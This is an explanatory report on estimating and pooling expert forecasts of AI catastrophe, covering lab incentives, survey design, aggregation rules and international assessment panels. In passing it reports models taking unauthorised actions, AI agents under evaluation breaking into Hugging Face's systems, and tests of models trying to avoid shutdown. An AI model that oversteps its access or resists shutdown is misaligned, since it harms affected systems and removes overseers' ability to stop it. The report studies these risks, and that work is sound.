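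The charge is plausible in principle because some costs of regulation are the same for companies of any size. If audits cost $10 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10% at one that earns $100 million. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that tighter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

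If the wait applied only to the most advanced developers, companies just behind them could use the time to catch up, and Anthropic would be among those losing ground. If it applied to everyone who reached the same level, it would slow them all and would tend to preserve their order. So whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on details such as who it covers.

Amodei's proposals are weak evidence of whether he is sincere, because someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI and someone who wanted protection from rivals could both ask for binding rules on all frontier developers. In the odds formula, the strength of this evidence is close to 1. Amodei has replied on X that equating regulation with capture is oversimplified, and that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Many regulations do limit corporate power, but that doesn't show whether this one would. One can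 also accept his warning but distrust his remedy, as Noah (2026) does in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, which supports regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than requests. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks has said the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. The companies have voluntarily slowed down to some extent. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions, and Parekh (2026) writes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of Amodei's wait. But these steps cost the companies fairly little, and the incidents would have given any company reason to pause. OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

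AI companies' failure to stop altogether doesn't prove that their leaders' warnings are insincere either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Suppose two companies both put the risk at 10% if they race, 9% if one of them stops and 3% if both slow down. A company that stopped alone would give up its business to reduce the risk by one percentage point, whereas an enforced agreement to slow down would reduce it by seven. The leaders of either company could therefore keep building and ask for regulation while believing their own warnings.

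Sacks told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", as reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. An official might say this to protect American industry, or because he had looked at the arguments for concern and found them weak. National officials also don't all have the same incentives, since those whose voters dislike AI may gain by sounding worried. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI leaders have become a political liability in Washington.

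### Why public cases can't show what typical staff think

The July letter had 1,171 signatures at one point, but it doesn't show what share of staff signed. That count would be about 12% if 10,000 employees had been eligible, or about 2% if 50,000 had been. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared their managers or never seen the letter. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, some employees may have felt pressure to add their names.

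The signatories also did not give probabilities. They agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI development outrunning human control, which someone could have signed whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Resignations and viral posts are even less representative. An employee who puts the risk at 0.1% has no reason to resign over it, and a post saying so would be unlikely to reach the 110 million views that Axios reports for Coxon's. Among the AI authors in the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5%, but about one in twenty put the risk at 70% or more. A company of 1,000 people with the same spread of estimates would have about 50 who put it that high. If three of them resigned in public, the staff would appear deeply alarmed, even though half of them put the risk at 5% or less.

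Hubinger's figure isn't unusually high for an AI researcher, since 47% of those authors gave 10% or more. His claim is stronger than theirs, because he meant literal extinction within ten years. But he works on alignment, and safety specialists give higher estimates than other researchers wherever they work, so his answer is weak evidence of how working at Anthropic affects estimates.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones. If true, this would count against the idea that people with the most valuable shares play down risk. But Marks gave no figures, and senior staff might also gain most from advertising the power of their products.

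Worry about AI can lead people to join AI companies as well as leave them, so we can't assume that these companies end up with only the least worried people. Coxon left Anthropic because he was worried about AI. In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee. Semafor reports that he did so to reduce the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

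Departures can also change a group's average estimate even if no one changes their mind. If nine members of a team put the risk at 5% and a tenth puts it at 60%, their mean is 10.5%. If the tenth person resigns, the mean falls to 5%.

### Energy costs: a field with measurements

Researchers have measured the effects of employer and region more directly for energy technologies, using expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building a nuclear plant in 2030. The experts gave low, middle and high estimates for several reactor types, and most did so for several levels of public research funding.

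The researchers then used regression to compare groups while holding reactor type and research funding constant. They report that industry experts expected costs about 32% higher than academics did, that public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher, and that Americans expected costs 22% lower than Europeans. These are approximations from a logarithmic scale. Converting the estimates in their main model exactly gives:

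Industry compared with academia: e^0.312 − 1 ≈ 37% higher

Public sector compared with academia: e^0.141 − 1 ≈ 15% higher

United States compared with the European Union: 1 − e^(−0.220) ≈ 20% lower

People who work in the nuclear industry were the most pessimistic group about the cost of nuclear power, although self-interest might be expected to make them present it as cheap. Anadón and colleagues suggest that industry experts think more about labour, licensing and permits, and that Europeans had recently seen building projects run over budget. A determined critic could still find a motive, since a company that wants subsidies may prefer high cost estimates.

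Individual experts differed more than the groups did. Middle estimates ran from about $500 to $14,000 per kilowatt, partly because they covered different reactors and funding levels. Employer, region, reactor type and funding together explained about 23% of the variation. Allowing for each expert's tendency to go high or low raised that to 62%. Because 67 people supplied all 393 middle estimates, the group differences are less certain than they would be with 393 independent estimates.

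The nuclear results don't carry over to other technologies. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues) combined five studies of solar power, covering 65 experts, and found that neither employer nor nationality affected the middle estimates. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini) compared 16 studies of five technologies, covering 169 experts. Academics gave more optimistic best-case cost estimates than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic ones for biofuels.

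If experts with the same kind of employer can be optimistic about one technology and pessimistic about another, we have no general rule about industry experts to apply to AI. Nemet and colleagues think the experts' different experiences may explain the pattern. For instance, companies had built far more solar power than nuclear power in recent decades, which may have given academics and industry experts a similar sense of solar's future costs.

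The regional results are also harder to interpret because each expert estimated costs for the region where they worked. Europeans may have expected higher nuclear costs because building in Europe really would cost more. Forecasts of human extinction don't have this problem, since extinction would be the same event for everyone.

If working in industry changed AI risk estimates by 37%, as in the nuclear results, an estimate of 5% would become about 7%. A survey that reports medians of round numbers could easily miss that difference, and it couldn't explain the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Interests could affect AI risk estimates more, though, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk the way experts on nuclear costs can check theirs against real power stations.

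### Studies that could separate belief from interest

The three explanations predict different results in studies that researchers could run now.

| Study | Misreporting | Motivated belief | Choice of job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named and anonymous answers | Answers differ | No difference | No difference |
| Same people before and after they change jobs | Public answers change on joining, private ones don't | Private answers change after joining | The gap exists before joining |
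| Payment for accuracy | The gap narrows | The gap may narrow a little | Little change |

Researchers would compare named and anonymous answers by telling a random half of a company's staff that their names will appear beside their estimates, and promising the other half anonymity. About 390 people in each half would give a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share who answer 10% or more. The promise of anonymity has to be believable, which is difficult when a job title and team are enough to identify someone.

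Each person can privately flip a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but it's easy to estimate the share of the group that puts the risk that high. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin, so the true share is about (70% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 40%.

Following people who change jobs would show how much of the gap existed before the change. Suppose future safety researchers give an average risk estimate of 15% before they take the job and 18% a year later, while similar people who stay in other jobs go from 5% to 6%. The final gap is 12 points, but 10 of them were there at the start. The new job can account for only the other two, and those could come from what people learned at work rather than from what they stand to gain.

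To separate the effect of what forecasters have learned from the effect of what they stand to gain, researchers would need cases where someone's financial stake changes but their information doesn't. A company's share offering may provide such cases. Researchers could ask staff for estimates before and after they sell their shares, and compare any change with that among colleagues who aren't yet allowed to sell.

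### Paying for accuracy when the event is extinction

Payment for accuracy makes misreporting expensive, at least if the payment is large enough to matter. A $100 prize won't influence someone with $1 million in company shares. For ordinary events, the Brier score gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes the probability is p and reports r, their expected penalty is:

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

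This is smallest when r equals p, so they do best by reporting what they believe. With extinction, nobody will be there to collect the penalty if the event happens. The first half of the sum disappears and leaves:

(1 − p) × r²

Reporting zero now brings the smallest penalty, whatever the person believes. Someone certain that humanity will survive and someone who puts the risk at 50% would both have a financial reason to write 0%.

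Paying the worried person in advance avoids this problem, but such bets would reveal little about moderate estimates of risk. Suppose a sceptic hands over $100 today, to be repaid with interest in ten years if humanity survives. At 3% a year, a person who saw no risk would agree to repay up to about $134. A person who put the risk at 10% would agree to about $149, because they expect a one-in-ten chance of never having to pay. The $15 difference is small, and someone who saw no risk but badly needed cash might also agree to $149.

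The reciprocal scoring used in the 2022 forecasting tournament avoids the problem because it pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers. A forecaster who reports r receives a penalty of (r − m)², where m is the other group's median, so the best report is the forecaster's expectation of m. Organisers can calculate the penalty within days.

Agreement with another group can't show whether that group is right. If everyone in the group plays the risk down to 1%, a forecaster paid to match them will earn most by answering 1%, even if they privately believe the risk is 10%. Experts would also have reason to give lower answers if organisers paid them to match superforecasters rather than safety researchers.

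Agreement scoring is more useful as a check for concealment. Researchers could ask company staff for their own estimates and pay them for predicting the median of their colleagues' anonymous answers. If staff publicly put the risk at 2% but expected their colleagues to put it at 10% in private, that would suggest people at the company were hiding their concern. But employees can misjudge one another, so researchers would also need to check the prediction against the anonymous answers.

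## Methods for combining estimates from different groups

Policymakers who want a single number from several estimates of AI risk may pool them, which means combining the probabilities by a stated rule. The result can depend heavily on the rule. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

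The rules give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the forecasters. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive the conditions under which each common rule gives the correct probability. These conditions concern what the numbers mean and how the sources are related, so choosing a rule requires a view about why the groups disagree.

### The median

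The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two, so a few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers.

The median also avoids a distortion that affects the ordinary average. Someone who believes the risk is 1% could give a number 10 or 20 percentage points too high, but at most one point too low. Random errors therefore tend to push the average towards 50%, as *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains.

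The median works badly when people fall into two camps. If 51 of 100 people answer 1% and 49 answer 50%, the median is 1%. If two people change their answer from 1% to 50%, the median jumps to 50%, while the mean rises only from 25% to 26%. The adversarial collaboration had eleven people on each side. If every concerned participant gave a higher estimate than every sceptic, the median of all 22 would depend only on the highest estimate among the sceptics and the lowest in the concerned group.

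### The arithmetic mean of probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

Pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple case in which we should average experts' probabilities. Suppose one expert has taken all the evidence into account and the others have nothing to add, but we can't tell which expert is the good one. If we trust some experts more than others, we should weight their probabilities by how likely each expert is to be the good one.

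For the adversarial collaboration, let w be our confidence that the concerned group has the better theory of how AI will develop:

Pooled probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

Equal confidence gives 10.1%. Even someone with only 10% confidence in the concerned group would get 2.1%, well over ten times the sceptics' figure.

This case resembles many real disputes about AI. *Why They Disagree* classifies 37% of the differences in debates about extinction as disputes over what causes what, and only 19% as disputes over facts. If two groups have incompatible theories, at most one theory can be right, and an average of their estimates weighted by confidence is a reasonable way to express our uncertainty about which.

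The weakness of the arithmetic mean is that high estimates dominate it. If the sceptics' estimate had been a hundred times lower, at 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the pooled figure would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%. A reader of the essay gives the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth, who doesn't understand lotteries, says 10%. Their average is 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

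The arithmetic mean can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, see independent evidence, and both arrive at 80%. Their mean is 80%, but Tammet and colleagues show that the correct combined probability is 94%, because each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks.

### The geometric mean of odds

To take the geometric mean of odds, multiply the odds of all n forecasters, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability:

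Pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80), and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The product of these odds is 0.0003, and its square root, 0.0173, is their geometric mean. Dividing 0.0173 by 1.0173 converts the mean back to a probability of 1.7%.

This rule is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, the pooled figure would have fallen tenfold, to 0.17%. In the lottery example, the rule gives about one in 20 million, which is much more reasonable than 1%.

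The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when an extreme estimate is a sign of knowledge. Another reader of the essay simulated forecasters who followed the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those who followed it longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean. The same reader reports that the geometric mean of odds also does better on real questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

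This reasoning may not apply to extinction. A forecast of 0.12% is further from 50% than 20% is, but if we start out thinking that new technologies almost never wipe out humanity, 20% is the more extreme forecast, and we would expect the people making it to have special evidence. Tammet and colleagues also find that the rule is exactly right only in special cases, such as when both forecasters repeat the same evidence, or when both exaggerate independent evidence by a particular amount. Forecasters repeating the same evidence wouldn't differ by a factor of 170, and nobody has measured how much either side exaggerates, so the 1.7% estimate is no better founded than the 10.1% estimate.

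The geometric mean of odds also has practical problems, because a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, however high the other answers are. At least 5% of the AI authors who answered the general extinction question in 2023 gave 0%, so analysts would first have to replace those zeros. Adamczewski had the same problem with the survey's timing data and decided against replacing zeros for headline results, because the result depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose 95 people answer 5% and five answer 0%. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a pooled probability of 4.1%, while replacing them with one in a million gives 3.0%.

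Pooled probabilities may also not sum to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. We could scale these up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

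### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast further from the middle, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power above one:

Extremised odds = (pooled odds)^γ, with γ > 1

The justification for extremising, or moving a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1, is that forecasters may hold separate information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Each should now put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so someone combining them can't tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremise.

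There is good evidence that extremising can help with ordinary political questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested such a rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and the rule beat several widely used alternatives. But *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that the analyst is free to choose the power. The power that works best on old questions may work less well on new ones.

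The table uses a power of 1.5, chosen for illustration. The last column combines the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for specialists in other risks, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | Four tournament medians |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | 2.5% |
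| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.23% | 0.25% |

The arithmetic and geometric means are much closer for the tournament because its medians are closer together. However, the extremised figure of 0.25% is lower than all four medians. An estimate below all of them would be reasonable only if every group had started near 50% and found separate evidence that extinction was unlikely.

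Extremising should push a forecast away from the forecasters' shared starting belief, as *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes, and this need not be 50%. For two forecasters with fully separate evidence, Tammet and colleagues give a formula that is equivalent to:

Pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ starting odds

Applying it to 20% and 0.12% gives very different results depending on the starting belief:

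| Shared starting belief | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |

If both groups started at 0.1%, the concerned group must have found strong evidence of danger and the sceptics almost no evidence either way, so the pooled estimate is higher than either group's. If they started at 50%, both must have found evidence of safety, so the pooled estimate is lower than either group's.

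None of these figures suits the adversarial collaboration, whose participants had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from widely different sources need heavy extremising, but forecasts from a close team need little. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that forecasts from a team of superforecasters often need none.

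### Weighting by group

Pooling group medians discards the spread within each group and gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Superforecasters made up 89 of the tournament's 169 participants. Weighting the four medians by the number of people in each group lowers the arithmetic mean from 2.5% to 1.6% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.8% to 1.0%. The weights therefore matter slightly more than the choice between the two kinds of mean.

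The choice of weights matters less when combining the regional medians from the 2023 survey of AI authors. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% among researchers educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. The table shows the arithmetic mean of these medians under four weightings, assuming a median of 5% for all researchers educated outside Asia.

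| Weighting | Weight on Asia | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for Asia, Europe and North America | 33% | 6.7% |
| Replies to the survey | 39% | 7.0% |
| People invited to the survey (estimated) | 46% | 7.3% |
| Population of the three regions | 81% | 9.0% |

Correcting for the low response rate in Asia changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points. Any choice of weights would give a result between 5% and 10%.

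Reweighting individual answers and then taking the median could have an even smaller effect. The published figures are consistent with 50% of Asia-educated researchers and 45% of the others giving an estimate of 10% or more. The overall share giving such an estimate would then stay below 50% even with the population weights, so the median would stay below 10%.

Weighting can make an estimate less precise when it relies heavily on a few people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted replies that would give the same precision, assuming answers vary by the same amount in every region:

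Effective sample size = 1 ÷ sum of (each region's weight² ÷ its number of replies)

The regional timing results came from 1,609 people, but only 72 had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. Weighting by world population would give those 72 about 27% of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to roughly 630. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighted sampling to make future panels more representative. Their panel had only two people from Africa, so if five regions were weighted equally, each of those two people would account for a tenth of the result.

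Weighting responses to match the invitation list gives a better estimate of what published AI researchers think. Giving regions equal weight prevents a large research community from dominating the combined estimate. Weighting regions by population treats researchers as representatives of the people in their region, who would all be exposed to a catastrophe.

Fairness is a good reason to include people in decisions about which risks are acceptable, but representing them fairly doesn't make a forecast more accurate. For example, Asia's large population is not evidence that researchers educated there are better at predicting extinction.

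### Weighting by performance

We could improve accuracy by giving more weight to people who have shown they judge uncertainty well. The best-known way to do this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts answer both the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them.

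For each question, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, and the truth should fall between the low and high values 90% of the time. The analysts then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's record would be if their stated ranges were right, and informativeness rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product:

Weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness

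Suppose three experts score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 for accuracy, and 1, 2 and 3 for informativeness. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.003, so they receive about 71%, 28% and 0.4% of the weight. The third expert gives the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence, because the true values so often fall outside them.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They repeatedly weighted experts by their performance on 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested the weights on the rest. These performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. About three-quarters of the experts had records so poor that chance was an unlikely explanation.

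The review also tested whether some experts are consistently better than others by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if differences between experts were due to luck.

Much of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges rather than from weighting them by performance. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, while combining their full ranges with equal weights produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did. For example, experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, and the average of their middle values was 533. Combining their full ranges gave a figure close to 200, with or without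 performance weights.

The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one test, and the weights of seven of those eight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which calibration questions the analysts used. Cooke is also assessing his own method, although the data are public.

Performance weighting is harder to apply to rare harms from AI, because no forecaster has a track record on events such as human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that the lack of historical base rates makes estimates of misalignment and dangerous capabilities especially hard to calibrate. Even for ordinary events, it would take about 300 resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster's 1% predictions come true 1% or 3% of the time.

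Questions about AI progress are easier to find, but the choice of questions could determine which group gets more weight. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks and worse on climate technology. Weighting by accuracy on AI benchmarks would therefore move the combined estimate towards the experts' 3%, while using the climate questions would move it towards the superforecasters' 0.38%. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was also almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, so there is little reason to expect either set of weights to improve an extinction forecast.

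Calibration questions more closely related to AI risk would be more useful. Cooke and colleagues say that good ones often come from completed but unpublished experiments. AI companies could ask forecasters to predict the results of unpublished safety tests, such as how often a model tries to avoid shutdown. Their predictions would show who understands the behaviour of current systems, but not who is right about much more capable ones.

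### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates how much of the variation in answers comes from groups, from individuals and from question wording. A simple version for AI risk would be:

Answer = overall average + region effect + employer effect + wording effect + personal tendency + remaining error

The model estimates the effects of region, workplace and question wording together, so researchers can compare regions while adjusting for the other two. Adding a term for each combination of region and wording would test whether mentioning loss of control raises risk estimates more in some regions than in others.

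These models also guard against reading too much into small groups by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average. In a simple case, the share of a group's observed difference that remains is:

Variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance between people ÷ group size)

Suppose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, as in the survey of AI authors, and the true regional averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. If 600 people from one region average 6 points above everyone else, the model estimates a true difference of about 5.5 points. If only seven people average 6 points above everyone else, it estimates about 0.6.

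The 2023 survey's data would support only part of such a model. Each respondent saw one version of the extinction question, so analysts can't separate a person's general tendency to answer high from their reaction to that version. Separating the two would require each person to answer at least two versions, preferably weeks apart. Three or four broad regions are also too few to estimate the variance between regions well, so recording countries would help.

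A good model produces cleaner group averages, but analysts must still decide how much weight to give each group when pooling the estimates.

### Matching the method to the cause

The table matches common reasons for disagreement with the methods that suit them.

| Why the estimates differ | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Groups have separate evidence | Share the evidence, or combine the odds and correct for the starting belief |
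| Groups have incompatible theories | Arithmetic mean, weighted by confidence in each theory |
| Some people answer carelessly | Median |
| Some people have a reason to misreport | Anonymous answers, then the median |
| Groups saw different wordings | One wording for everyone, or a correction for the wording effect |
| The sample is unbalanced | Reweighting |
| Groups mean different events or have different values | Separate figures |

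When groups know different things, letting them talk is better than guessing how much their evidence overlaps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure for doing this. Experts study a detailed model of a risk, make private estimates, discuss their disagreements, and privately revise their estimates. The organisers then combine the revised estimates. If a large gap remains after a thorough discussion, missing information is unlikely to explain it, and a weighted arithmetic mean is more suitable than extremising.

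Pooling estimates only partly protects against self-interested answers. Suppose 100 employees all believe the risk is 10%, but 40 of them write 1% to protect their company. The median is still 10%, while the arithmetic mean falls to 6.4% and the geometric mean of odds to 4.1%. If 60 of them write 1%, the median falls to 1% and is the least accurate of the three. No formula can recover a group's honest beliefs from the answers alone once most of the group misreports.

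Differences in wording are easier to handle if researchers assign the versions at random. Adamczewski combined the survey's questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, weighting them equally because both should have the same answer. Pooling by the median gave a 50% chance by 2073, between the survey's original dates of 2047 and 2116. The same approach would be wrong for extinction within 100 years and extinction at any time, which are different events and should have different probabilities.

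Averaging can't resolve disagreements that come from values rather than probability estimates. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about who should be responsible for AI risks largely because of their values, such as their views on how much blame belongs to a distant cause.

A single number can also mislead when reasonable pooling rules would lead to different decisions. Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds of two estimates always fall on the same side of 50%, but decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much lower thresholds. Suppose a regulator would require extra safeguards if the risk were above 5%. Every rule gives a figure below 5% for the four tournament medians, so the choice of rule wouldn't matter. For the adversarial collaboration, the arithmetic mean (10.1%) would trigger the safeguards, but the geometric mean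 of odds (1.7%) would not. The regulator should then see both original estimates and the reasons for them, because the decision depends on how much confidence to place in each group's theory.

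## What assessment bodies do with divided estimates

The *International AI Safety Report* and a United Nations panel of 40 experts both assess AI risks for governments. Both draw on people from many countries, but neither gives a probability of catastrophe in its main findings. The evidence on regional differences suggests that a regionally balanced membership would hardly change such an estimate, though it probably has more effect on which harms are examined and who trusts the result.

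### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the science. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* lists 29 countries and three international organisations that nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel. Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil chose a university professor, according to the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages. Australia's representative was a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The United States is not among the nominators, and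 TIME reported in a headline that it had withheld support.

The report's regional balance is among its nominated advisers, who gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues. The chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The 2026 edition names 33 writers besides Bengio. Of the 31 who list an employer, 30 work for organisations based in Europe or North America and one works for Concordia AI, in Beijing. None lists an employer that builds the most advanced models, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the industry reviewers.

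Under the rules, a nominee who still disagrees with a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. The UK government wrote these rules for the first edition, but its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025, describes the same approach to dissent.

The report describes wider disagreement in words. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could agree with the second view, and so could someone who puts it at 0.1%, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. The wording doesn't show whether the experts' estimates differ by a factor of two or 500.

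The report does use probabilities for AI progress. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The report includes both figures without combining them.

The report could have treated danger in the same way. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when the 2022 tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38% for extinction were already available. Its writers included Hadshar, who had described that tournament in detail, and its senior advisers included Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the 2023 survey of AI authors because of its questions. The case for caution is reasonable, because the published figures measure extinction or mass death, and a loss of control could end in neither. But readers would have learned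 more from the figures with that warning than from the word "some".

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the membership rules:

- The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity.
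- The selection must take account of geographical and gender balance.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after their appointment.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to the panel, which has 19 women and 21 men, according to its FAQ. Based on the countries listed beside their names, 12 members are from Europe, 11 from Asia, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from the United States and Canada, and one each from Türkiye and Australia. Members from Europe and North America make up 38% of the panel, compared with 79% of the experts in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks.

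The nationality limit doesn't cover where members work. Hoda Heidari, for example, is listed under Iran but has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. The rules would allow more, as long as no company had more than two.

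By late 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report (2026) and one thematic brief. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. In the preliminary report, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it doesn't say in the executive summary how likely that is. The members describe the text as a broad consensus that none of them has to endorse in full.

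The brief followed an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusions. The panel's members say that stopping these agents doesn't guarantee control of more capable ones. They neither predict a severe loss of control nor treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

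The UN panel and Bengio's team also define "loss of control" differently. The panel uses the term for a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report adds the condition that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An agent that ignored instructions for a week until engineers unplugged it could meet the panel's definition but not the report's. If both bodies asked the same experts for the probability of loss of control, the panel's figure should be higher.

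Agreement between the two bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, two of the Safety Report's senior advisers sit on the panel, and the panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the Safety Report.

### Lessons from the climate panel

The usual model for assessment bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues, based on experience with climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action.

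Unlike the Safety Report, the IPCC seeks regional balance among its authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the scientists who lead each working group choose among them, considering region, gender and range of views. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC selected 721 experts from 90 countries, 44% of them from developing countries or economies in transition.

The IPCC also uses fixed terms for probability. Its 2010 guidance note, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. The IPCC reports confidence separately, on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The table applies the lower terms of the probability scale to median estimates from earlier sections. Because those estimates come from different questions, the table is meant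 to test the scale, not to rank the groups.

| IPCC term | Probability | Estimates of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Summit on existential security, 25% |
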